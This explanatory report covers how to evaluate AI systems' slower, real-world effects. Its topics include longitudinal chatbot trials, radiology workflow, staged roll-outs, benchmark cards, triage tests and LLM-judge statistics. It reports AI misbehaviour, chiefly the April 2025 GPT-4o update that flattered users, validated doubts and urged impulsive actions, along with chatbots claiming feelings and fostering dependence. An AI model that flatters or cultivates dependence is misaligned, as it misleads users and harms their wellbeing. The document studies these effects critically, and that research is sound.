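The Kenyan trial followed patients for 14 days after a clinic visit, long enough to see whether most treatments had failed. It was too short to show whether clinicians gradually stop checking their own work when software checks it for them, or whether clinics with the software start booking more patients per hour.

Some effects build up over repeated use. A chatbot that discourages people from seeing a doctor in one conversation out of a hundred would score 99% on a benchmark, but someone who talks to it once a day for a year has a 97% chance of getting that advice at least once (1 − 0.99³⁶⁵). Others depend on the user. A soothing reply about a headache may not harm most people but could be bad for someone who asks about the same headache every night. Still others arise when an organisation changes its work around the system, for example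 when a clinic with a chatbot stops answering the phone in the evening.

### Harms that develop through interaction

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, call the first kind interaction harms, such as inappropriate attachment to a chatbot, manipulation and overreliance. They argue that a test of single replies misses such harms when each reply looks harmless but the repeated pattern does damage, or when the harmful behaviour appears only after several turns. Earlier research they cite found that chatbots tend to claim feelings or a relationship with the user later in a conversation.

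They also object that most tests assume one universal user, although models adapt to the person they are talking to. Finally, they object to the outcome assumption, because software can detect manipulative language in a reply but not whether the language changed anyone's decision.

Longer automated conversations can deal with the first objection, and varied simulated users can partly deal with the second. ImpactBench and *CoMPASS* (2026) both attempt this. In *CoMPASS*, a simulated user withdraws from other people and becomes almost totally dependent on the chatbot. The paper argues that encouraging this is wrong whether or not companion chatbots are good for people on average. That seems right, so the benchmark is a reasonable test of a chatbot's behaviour. But it can't show how many real users become dependent, or whether a better-behaved chatbot would have prevented it.

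To measure effects on people, Ibrahim and colleagues propose starting with a realistic scenario, based on what the user wants and how they work with the system. The evaluator then writes down how they suspect a property of the model affects its behaviour, and how that behaviour changes the user. This hypothesis determines what to vary and what to measure, such as users' feelings and beliefs, their actions or the work they produce. Finally, the evaluator decides whether to use live participants, records of real conversations or simulated users.

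A health service worried about people asking its chatbot about headaches every night could recruit people with ordinary recurring headaches and randomly assign them a warm or a plain version of the chatbot. Over two months, it could measure their anxiety, how often they came back with the same question and whether they saw a doctor. It could test the dangerous cases with simulated users.

Ibrahim and colleagues add that once a human study has linked a behaviour to an effect, evaluators can go back to automated tests for that behaviour. This would save a lot of money, although the link may not hold for different users or a very different model.

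### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on chatbots and compulsive use.

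On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Because every group used a chatbot, the researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT caused either change. They mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

The comparisons between groups are more reliable. For the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. People given personal topics ended up lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. The largest of these differences, for dependence with the engaging voice, was 0.11, which is small whether it means points on the five-point scale or standard deviations.

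The condition "for the same amount of daily use" matters because the voices also made people talk longer. Participants averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Holding time constant leaves out any effect of those extra minutes, and a company deciding whether to add a voice would want to count that effect.

The trial's most worrying result is that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it and socialised less, even after the researchers accounted for each person's starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone who fell out with a friend in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Participants also averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. To test whether heavy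 use does harm, researchers could recruit willing heavy users and randomly assign some of them a daily limit.

### A month with a friendlier model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial that varied the strength of a chatbot's relationship-seeking behavior. The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, a model anyone can download, and found a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to this behavior. Adding to the activity in that direction made the model joke, claim to have feelings and express interest in the user, while subtracting made it cold and formal. The researchers made five versions this way, with strengths from −1 to +1.

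They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk with these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. Participants talked about either personal matters or British politics. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

The table compares people who had the relationship-seeking versions with those who had the relationship-avoiding ones.

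| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +6 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |

A one-session test would have greatly overstated the appeal of the friendlier versions and missed the attachment. At the end, people in the month-long study had about twice the odds of choosing to say goodbye to the chatbot as people who had talked to it once, though the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two studies. Attachment was strongest with a moderately friendly model, at a friendliness strength of 0.5. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was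 at about 0.3.

The intervals for health are narrow enough to rule out all but small average differences between the versions over a month, but an average can hide serious harm to a few people. Kirk and colleagues therefore also looked at individuals. For 23% of participants, sadness at parting rose over the month while their liking for the chatbot fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. That percentage means little by itself, because two trends that can each rise or fall make four groups, and chance alone could put about a quarter of participants in each. In the randomised comparison, which is better evidence, the friendlier versions produced one extra person with this pattern for every 23 users, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also personal.

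Using a downloaded model meant that no company could change it during the trial, but the model was smaller and older than the ones most people talk to.

Unlike the other two trials, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a randomly assigned group that was given no chatbot. For three weeks, participants either chatted with Replika, a popular companion app, or played word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial found no overall effect on the 183 participants' loneliness or relationships with other people, and four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming. But with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, far larger than the effects in the other two trials.

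### A year with a companion app

The longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and those who used them more at the time of the second survey reported lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically explained most of the link between heavier use and lower well-being.

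The association is weak. Each additional standard deviation of chatbot use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people, and each additional standard deviation of that time was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives a well-being loss of about 0.02 standard deviations through less time with other people. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside well-being. Chatbots may have displaced friends, or people who had lost touch with friends may have turned to chatbots.

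Most people in the first survey were also missing from the second. About 60% had left Prolific, so the researchers could no longer contact them. Those who returned had started out with lower well-being and had used the chatbots less intensively. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this with a statistical model of who came back, but it can't account for unrecorded causes. They also couldn't see Character.AI's internal changes, so they can't tell whether people were using much the same product at the time of both surveys.

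The month-long trials are better evidence about cause, and they found small average effects or none. But a month may be too short for someone to drift away from friends. No one has yet shown that companion chatbots help or harm the average user in the long run.

### The flattering update of April 2025

A company that tests with people before release can also miss a fault. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later because the model had become sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

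OpenAI had changed several things at once. During training, it scores a model's replies on several measures and adjusts the model to produce higher-scoring ones. The update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main measure's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check and some were more concerned about tone. OpenAI relied on the users' response and released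 the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Testing the update on more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in it, because people often enjoy flattery and so the fault registered as an improvement on the measures. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The trial by Kirk and colleagues found much the same problem, since the friendlier models made their best impression in the first session.

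OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

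This is the company's own account, and it gives no figures for the tests or for the number of people affected. It was also written in hindsight, and testers may have felt that other updates were slightly off when those turned out fine. A company that wants to rely on such impressions should record them before each release and later check how often they were right.

### When the work changes around the tool

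An accurate tool can also slow an organisation down. Angela Aristidou has described radiology teams that lost time using AI tools with high accuracy scores. Her 2026 MIT Technology Review article, *AI benchmarks are broken. Here's what we need instead*, argues against judging AI mainly by comparing it with one person on one task, because that comparison leaves out how the AI performs as part of more complex work.

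Tools that detect disease or sort urgent scans can slow radiologists down, because someone has to check whether each detection is false. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, makes this point in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026). Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 scans, 20 of which show a disease, and its tool is right 95% of the time on both healthy and diseased scans. The tool flags 19 of the 20 diseased scans and 49 healthy ones. If the radiologists still read every scan and spend an extra three minutes on each false alarm, the tool adds almost two and a half hours to their work, which its 95% accuracy score doesn't measure.

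Whether a tool adds or saves work depends largely on how the hospital uses it. In the Swedish MASAI trial, whose first results Lång and colleagues published in 2023, researchers randomly assigned about 80,000 women to standard breast screening, where two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The software rated each scan's risk, and generally only the riskiest went to two radiologists. This cut the number of readings by 44%. A hospital that used the same software but kept two readers for every scan would not have reduced the number of readings. Screening detected 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the other group. The trial counted readings, not minutes, so the saving in time may have been different.

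Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) reports that an AI tool helped radiologists find more brain aneurysms, which are weak spots in arteries that can burst. A hospital might reasonably accept slower reading in return, but it has to measure both detection and reading time to judge the trade-off.

A model's accuracy also doesn't predict how many staff a hospital will need. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* notes that a model released in 2017 could detect pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, yet demand for radiologists is at a record high. This shows that a hospital shouldn't plan its staffing from a benchmark, though not that AI created work, since many things affect demand for radiologists. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes EDITH, a British trial of AI in breast screening, but warns that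 the tool won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

Evidence of this kind is scarce. In 2023 England's National Health Service set up a fund to introduce AI for chest scans across 12 regional imaging networks. Nuffield Trust's *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, an evaluation of the rollout's early stages, says very few studies had looked at how such tools work in practice, including what they cost, how hospitals buy and prepare for them, and what staff and patients experience.

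### Methods for slow effects

No single method can study both how a year of using a chatbot affects a person and how a hospital reorganises around an AI system. The methods below are ordered roughly from those best at showing what a system caused in individuals to those better at detecting unexpected effects.

In **repeated-measures trials**, researchers randomly assign people to a system, then question or test them several times. These trials can show what effects the system caused only if they include a group that doesn't use it; otherwise they can only compare versions, as in the trial by Fang and colleagues. Even with random assignment, the participants may not be typical users. Someone paid to chat for five minutes a day may react differently from someone who seeks out an AI companion late at night.

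Dropout can undo the benefit of random assignment. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 of 1,000 users lonelier. If half of those 100 leave the study but only a tenth of the others do, the final survey will include 50 lonelier people out of 860, and the rate of harm will appear to be about 6% instead of 10%. Researchers should pay people to answer the last survey even if they have stopped using the chatbot, and should report how many people left each group and what they were like at the start.

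A company may also update its model during a trial. In a study of ChatGPT in late April 2025, participants would have talked to the flattering version for a few days without the researchers knowing. Researchers can ask the company to keep one version available for the whole trial, or at least record the version used in each conversation. If the model changes anyway, a comparison with people who had no chatbot is still fair, but the result applies to a mixture of two models.

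**Diaries and interviews** can reveal effects that no one thought to measure. For example, a man might mention that he used to ring his sister about his headaches and now asks the chatbot. In *Human Subjects Research*, Waters suggests a question for workplaces: "Are people more productive, or just busier?" Watching people work can help answer it, because staff who are used to checking false alarms may no longer mention them.

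Diaries and interviews can't show how common an effect is or what would have happened without the system. People who keep a diary for three months are likely to be unusually organised, and writing down every conversation may change how they use the chatbot. If the chatbot is updated, a dated diary can record when someone noticed a difference, but that person may be wrong about the cause. Both methods are most useful before a trial, to help researchers decide what to measure, and after it, to help them explain the result.

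Researchers can also combine interviews with data on more people. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) uses both interviews with users and a quasi-experiment on social media data. In a quasi-experiment, researchers try to make a fair comparison without random assignment, for example by matching people who start using a companion app with similar people who don't. This can cover far more people over a longer time than interviews can, but people who start using an app may differ from the others in ways that their posts don't show.

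**Staged roll-outs** are the best of these methods for institutions. An organisation introduces the system at some sites first and uses the others for comparison until their turn comes. The simplest estimate subtracts the change at the comparison sites from the change at the sites with the system:

effect = (after − before, with the system) − (after − before, without it)

Suppose six hospitals get a tool for chest scans in January. By June their average wait for a report has fallen from 60 hours to 52, while the average at six hospitals without the tool has fallen from 62 to 57. The tool's estimated effect is (52 − 60) − (57 − 62) = −3, or a saving of three hours. An estimate based only on the hospitals with the tool would have been eight hours.

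This assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the tool, which is unlikely if the most eager hospitals go first, so the organisation should draw lots for the order. Twelve hospitals is still a small sample, and counting more scans at each one won't make up for that. Hospitals that stop using the tool should still count in the group that received it. If the supplier updates the tool in April, hospitals that start in July will never use the old version, so a difference between early and late starters could come from the update as well as from experience with the tool.

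Even this design measures only what happens at the sites. If every hospital in a country buys the same tool and medical schools then train fewer radiologists, no unaffected site is left for comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise argue that controlled studies in general can measure effects on individuals and still miss changes in professions and institutions.

**Incident reports** are accounts of harm or near misses from users, staff or the public. They are inexpensive to collect and can include events too rare to appear in a small trial. A careful investigation can sometimes establish that a system's advice contributed to one person's injury. But calculating a rate of reported incidents also requires the number of uses. A chatbot with 10 reports from 50,000 conversations has nearly seven times as many per conversation as one with 30 reports from a million, despite having fewer reports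 in total.

Some people are also less likely than others to report problems. A patient who received the wrong medicine may complain, but someone who has slowly stopped seeing friends may not notice the change, and someone who has given up on the system may not bother to complain. A sudden rise in reports after an update is a useful warning, particularly if each report records the version. News coverage can also cause a rise, so the next step should be to test the old and new versions on the same conversations.

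NIST's ARIA programme combines model testing, red teaming and field testing with real users. Using all three on one application can show whether a problem found in the model also occurs in ordinary use. Measuring the application's effect also requires a comparison group that does the same tasks without it. Short sessions can't reveal whether people come to depend on the application or whether it changes how an institution such as a clinic works. Volunteers may also differ from other users, and the results may no longer apply once the company updates the application.

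ARIA's status since its 2025 pilot is unclear. NIST's more prominent tests in 2026 are of AI companies' upcoming models and focus instead on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to *China Thwarts Meta's Agentic Ambition, U.S. Evaluates Upcoming Models, AI Diagnoses Mammograms*. A health service therefore shouldn't assume that a government programme has tested its chatbot with real users. It can copy ARIA's combination of tests on a small scale, then introduce the chatbot at a few randomly chosen clinics and keep measuring its effects after the first month.

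## Deciding when an automated score is enough

Few organisations can afford a trial, a user panel and a staged roll-out for every AI product they buy, so they have to decide which claims need that kind of evidence. Official guidance doesn't settle this yet. NIST wrote in January 2026 that consistent practices for AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document on evaluations, but it doesn't cover how to interpret the results.

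### From a claim to the evidence it needs

Suppose an advice charity wants a chatbot that tells people which state benefits they can claim. The supplier reports a score of 92% on a benchmark of 500 cases.

The charity should start by writing its claim in one sentence that names the people, the result and the alternative, such as "People who use the chatbot receive more of the benefits they qualify for than people who use our website." The 92% score is fairly direct evidence that the chatbot gets the benefit rules right, but that is a claim about the model rather than about people.

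The next step is to list what else must be true for the score to support that sentence. People would have to mention their savings, understand the answer and fill in the form, and the benefits office would have to approve their application. The first is a task assumption, which the charity can check in records of conversations. The other three are outcome assumptions.

The charity then has to match the evidence to the cost of a mistake. If the chatbot gets an office's opening hours wrong, someone wastes a bus fare. If it wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify, they may lose thousands of pounds and never find out. Suppose 10,000 people use the chatbot each year and each such mistake costs the user £2,000. If the chatbot wrongly turns away 1% of them, they lose £200,000 a year in total, so a £30,000 study is worth paying for if it has a reasonable chance of helping the charity find and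 fix even a problem of that size. The charity also needs more evidence before release about mistakes that users can't notice, since complaints won't reveal them afterwards.

### A BenchmarkCard for the benefits chatbot

Raman and colleagues propose a form for this exercise, called a BenchmarkCard. A benchmark's designers answer a few factual questions about it once. Anyone who wants to rely on the benchmark then adds whether each answer holds in their own setting. This card applies those questions to the invented example of the charity.

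| Question | Assumption | Designers' answer | Does it hold for the charity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the benchmark for? | – | Testing whether a model can name the benefits a household qualifies for | Partly. The charity also wants people to claim them |
| Who wrote the cases? | Task | Six experienced benefits advisers | No. Claimants will describe their own situations |
| Do the cases include all the information needed? | Task | Yes, including income, rent, savings and ages | No. People may leave out savings or a partner's wages |
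| Is each case one message or a conversation? | Task | One message | No. People will ask follow-up questions |
| Does the benchmark treat the model's answer as the final decision? | Outcome | Yes | No. The person decides whether to apply, and the benefits office decides the claim |
| What does the score measure? | Outcome | The share of cases with the correct list of benefits | No. The charity cares about benefits received |

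Even if every answer in the column is "no", the benchmark can still be useful. If the charity is choosing between three chatbots and can't find a closer benchmark, the top scorer is a sensible one to try first.

The charity should add two lines to the card, stating which version of the chatbot the supplier tested and how often the automatic scorer agrees with the charity's advisers, because the cards describe a benchmark and not the product under test. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet tested whether BenchmarkCards improve decisions. The form is still useful as a checklist and takes perhaps an hour to fill in.

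### Testing the assumptions in stages

Raman and colleagues follow the card with a five-step procedure they call staged evaluation. The first step is to compare the card with the intended use, as in the last column above. In the second, the charity collects data on the task assumptions, for example a few hundred past enquiries to its advisers, used with the senders' consent.

In the third step, the charity runs the chatbot on those enquiries and measures how far its accuracy falls. If accuracy falls from 92% to 75% because people don't mention their savings, the supplier can make the chatbot ask about savings, and the charity can test again on new enquiries. The charity moves on once the remaining drop is small enough to accept.

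The fourth step is to rank the outcome assumptions by how much they matter and how uncertain they are. The charity's records may show how many people apply after an adviser tells them to, but a chatbot may be less persuasive. The fifth step is to test the most important assumptions with people, for example by randomly giving visitors the chatbot or the website and counting successful claims. The charity could also change the service to make an assumption more likely to hold. Raman and colleagues suggest reminders, and an adviser could phone everyone who seems to qualify.

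They answer the objection that this costs too much by arguing that task assumptions need only a few samples, and that most of the cost comes at the start. But detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% takes about 200 cases of each kind at 80% power. With 20 of each, the charity would probably miss a fall that large. Testing 200 enquiries still costs far less than a trial, and if the chatbot fails on them, the charity doesn't need to run one yet.

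### Why a failure can settle more than a pass

A chatbot's safety for people depends on several things going right in turn. An automated test that finds one of them going badly wrong can be enough to stop a release, but passing that test leaves the others untested.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the part of ChatGPT for health questions that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without findings such as blood results. They varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care such as poor insurance, and whether a friend had offered an opinion on the symptoms, which made 960 prompts. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency. In 33 of the 64 responses to clear emergencies, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going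 to the emergency department.

No people took part, and the test didn't need them to show that the product could give such answers. A second result is more clear-cut. When a message described a 27-year-old's thoughts of taking a lot of pills, a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses. When the same message also included normal blood results, the banner appeared in none. If a company requires the banner for every such message, one confirmed case without it shows that the product doesn't meet the requirement.

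The product also passed a test, never choosing too low a level of urgency in 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta. The responses covered only those four conditions, and if they were 128 independent cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. They also don't show whether someone having a stroke would describe it clearly, read the reply and call for help.

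But a failing score needs checking too. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the basic versions of the same 60 cases to six leading models in four formats. The share of answers to emergency cases that counted as not urgent enough depended heavily on the format.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Not urgent enough |
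|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

In the third row, every answer that counted as a failure fell in the "within 24 to 48 hours" category. The researchers read these answers and found advice to be seen the same day, often with an instruction to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. Across all the cases, 60% of the free-text answers to the rewritten messages made the advice depend on something the patient hadn't yet said or measured. A test that stops after one reply can't score what happens next. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend scripting the patient's answers in advance, so that the model can ask its questions before anyone marks its advice.

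The answer key was also open to dispute. Asthma cases made up 28 of the original 33 failures, and a physician who reviewed the new answers didn't agree that those cases were clear emergencies. The 52% failure rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. But this evidence doesn't show that ChatGPT Health catches them reliably, because the six models were tested outside the product. The finding about the missing banner is still valid because it doesn't depend on the answer format.

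Before a failure permanently blocks a release, someone qualified should read the failed replies, a second expert should confirm the answer key, and the developer should repeat the test in a format closer to normal use. These checks take days, and the developer can delay the release that long if the failure is serious.

### Testing the product people use

Most researchers test a model through its API, the connection that lets software send it questions, but the public uses a finished product. To see how much this matters, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, submitted 50 questions that patients had posted on a medical website to two models, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. They submitted each question to each model three times through the API and three times through ChatGPT, matching the settings as closely as they could. They later tested GPT-5.3 in ChatGPT Health.

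GPT-5.3's replies included a request for more information 54% of the time through the API, 76% in ChatGPT and 91% in ChatGPT Health. With GPT-5.4, the rate was higher through the API (77%) than in ChatGPT (52%). An evaluator therefore can't correct API results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

The medical content differed much less. With GPT-5.3, two replies to the same question shared about 65% of their medical concepts if both came through the same route, and about 62% if one came from the API and the other from ChatGPT. The replies also mentioned similar levels of care. So an API test may be a fair guide to whether a chatbot mentions hospital, but a poor guide to whether it asks how fast a headache came on. Missing information was a large part of the problem in the ten-scenario medical trial, so testing a different version from the one people use could miss what matters most to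 them.

ChatGPT Health also failed to switch on for eight of the 50 questions, even though the researchers had selected it. All eight were about someone else's health. A parent asking about a child might therefore get a different product from the one an evaluator tested, and an API test could not detect this.

The accounts in this study had no chat history, memory or medical records, and Pu and colleagues expect that adding them would widen the differences. They want regulators to make companies give researchers large-scale access to the consumer version. The charity is in a better position than an outside researcher because it is the customer. It can require in the contract a test copy of the finished chatbot that has the same instructions, documents and filters as the one claimants will use. It can also record the version and date of every test.

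### When the model changes before the trial ends

A supplier could object that evidence from trials with people arrives too late to be useful. If a product gets a new model every six weeks, an 18-month trial will end 13 versions behind, and only automated tests are fast enough to cover every update. By then, a benchmark of the current version may be better evidence than a trial of one that no longer exists. Waiting for the trial also keeps people on the old version when a better one is ready.

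Published research supports the complaint about delay. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 papers and found that the typical randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before publication. For preprints, which researchers post before peer review, the gap was three months.

The researchers attribute the lag in trials more to the choice of model than to the length of trials. Of the randomised trials that named a model, 62% had tested a family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still being updated, trials were no further behind than other research. But that group included only 22 trials, and slow trials are more likely to end up with a discontinued model because their model has more time to go out of date. The length of trials could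 therefore still be a large part of the cause.

Their practical suggestion, which doesn't depend on settling this, is to design trials so that the model can be replaced. The charity could test its benefits service as a whole, with whatever model is current. Each month it could randomly assign 60 new people to the chatbot or the website and give them the same kinds of task. With 30 people in each group, one month's result would have a margin of error of about 25 points, so the charity could detect only a very large difference. With a year's results combined, the margin would be about 7 points. The combined result would describe a service that changed during the year, but claimants use that same changing service.

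Some evidence from testing with people also remains useful after the model changes. For example, if a panel shows that people forget to mention a partner's wages, the charity can add messages with that omission to its automated tests and run them on every later version.

For risky uses, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a shadow deployment, in which the system runs alongside the existing service and staff record its answers without acting on them. The charity's advisers could compare the chatbot's answers with their own for a month. This would test the chatbot's advice on real enquiries without putting anyone at risk, but it couldn't show how claimants would respond.

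The charity and its supplier also need to agree in advance which updates require new evidence from people. Medical-device regulation is one model for this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2024) recommends that makers of AI-enabled devices describe planned changes beforehand, and how they will develop, validate and introduce them. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

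For the benefits chatbot, the rules might look like this:

- After a correction to a benefit rate, the supplier reruns the automated tests.
- After a change of model or hidden instructions, advisers also mark 200 new conversations.
- After a change to what the chatbot asks or how it presents advice, a panel of users tries it before release.
- Before the chatbot takes on a new job, such as filing claims itself, the charity runs a new controlled comparison.

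If an update changes the chatbot's behaviour unexpectedly, the next rule down should apply, even if the supplier calls the update minor. For example, if the chatbot suddenly asks half as many questions, a panel should try it.

### Combining human and automatic marks

The 200 conversations in the second rule can help estimate the system's score as well as check the judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that a small set of human marks gives a noisy estimate, while a large set of judge marks gives a biased one. Prediction-powered inference combines the two.

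Suppose an LLM judge marks 5,000 of the chatbot's conversations and passes 80%. Advisers mark a random 200 of the same conversations, and their marks average 12 points lower than the judge's. The estimate is the judge's average plus the average difference between the human and automatic marks:

estimate = 0.80 + (−0.12) = 0.68

To calculate the margin of error, the charity needs to know how much the differences vary. If advisers failed 29 conversations that the judge passed, and passed 5 that it failed, the standard deviation of the differences would be about 0.4. The margin is then:

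1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 5,000 + 0.4² / 200) ≈ 0.057

The estimate is 68%, give or take about 5.7 points. The 200 human marks alone would also give about 68%, with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 / 200), or about 6.5 points. Adding 5,000 automatic marks narrowed the margin by less than a point.

The gain is small because almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the second term under the square root, which depends on the 200 human marks. Even if the judge marked a million conversations, the margin would only fall to about 5.5 points. What matters is how closely the judge's marks follow the advisers' from one conversation to the next. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human marks the combination is worth:

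n_eff = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of human marks, N is the total number of conversations, and ρ² is the square of the correlation between the two sets of marks. In the example, ρ² is about 0.34, so combining the 200 human marks with the judge's marks gives an estimate as precise as one from about 297 human marks alone. To get the full benefit, the charity has to reduce the judge's weight to about two-thirds, which lowers the margin of error to about 5.3 points. If ρ² were 0.6, the estimate would be as precise as one from about 470 human marks. However, a judge whose pass rate is 12 points too high can't have a ρ² above about 0.53 in this example.

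Arawjo's simulations suggest aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, ignoring the judge if ρ² is below 0.2, and having at least 30 human marks for each system. Arawjo also found that scores still need correcting when agreement is high. On rating scales, uncorrected scores produced the most false findings when agreement was between 0.8 and 0.9, probably because when a judge has little random error, its remaining bias looks like a real difference.

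The method can also save only a limited amount of human marking on the newest models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no correction of this kind can save more than half of the human marks. This limit may not apply to the charity, because a judge that has the correct list of benefits for each case may be more accurate than the chatbot, which has to work the list out.

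The charity can't reuse the 12-point correction for the next model either, since judges make different mistakes with different models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on exam questions in maths and biology. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models ranked the worse one higher with high confidence. The charity's rules therefore call for 200 new conversations after each change of model.

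### Which claims an automated score can support

The following table sorts claims, including the charity's 68%, by the evidence they need.

| Claim | Is an automated score enough? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The new version still gives the correct benefit rates in 500 fixed cases | Yes | A checked answer key |
| The product sometimes omits a required crisis banner | Yes | Someone to confirm the failures in the product itself |
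| The right customer received the right refund | Yes, if the database records it | Nothing more for this claim |
| Advisers would accept about 68% of the chatbot's conversations | After validation | Human marks on a random sample for each version |
| The chatbot asks about savings when people don't mention them | After validation | Real opening messages, sent to the finished product |
| Customers would succeed more often with version B than with version A | After validation | A simulated user that has ranked similar versions as people do |
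| People understand the advice | No | Readers who explain what they would do next |
| People make better decisions than they would with the website | No | A controlled comparison |
| More people receive the benefits they qualify for | No | A trial or staged roll-out that records successful claims |
| Regular users don't come to depend on a companion chatbot | No | Months of follow-up, with a comparison group |
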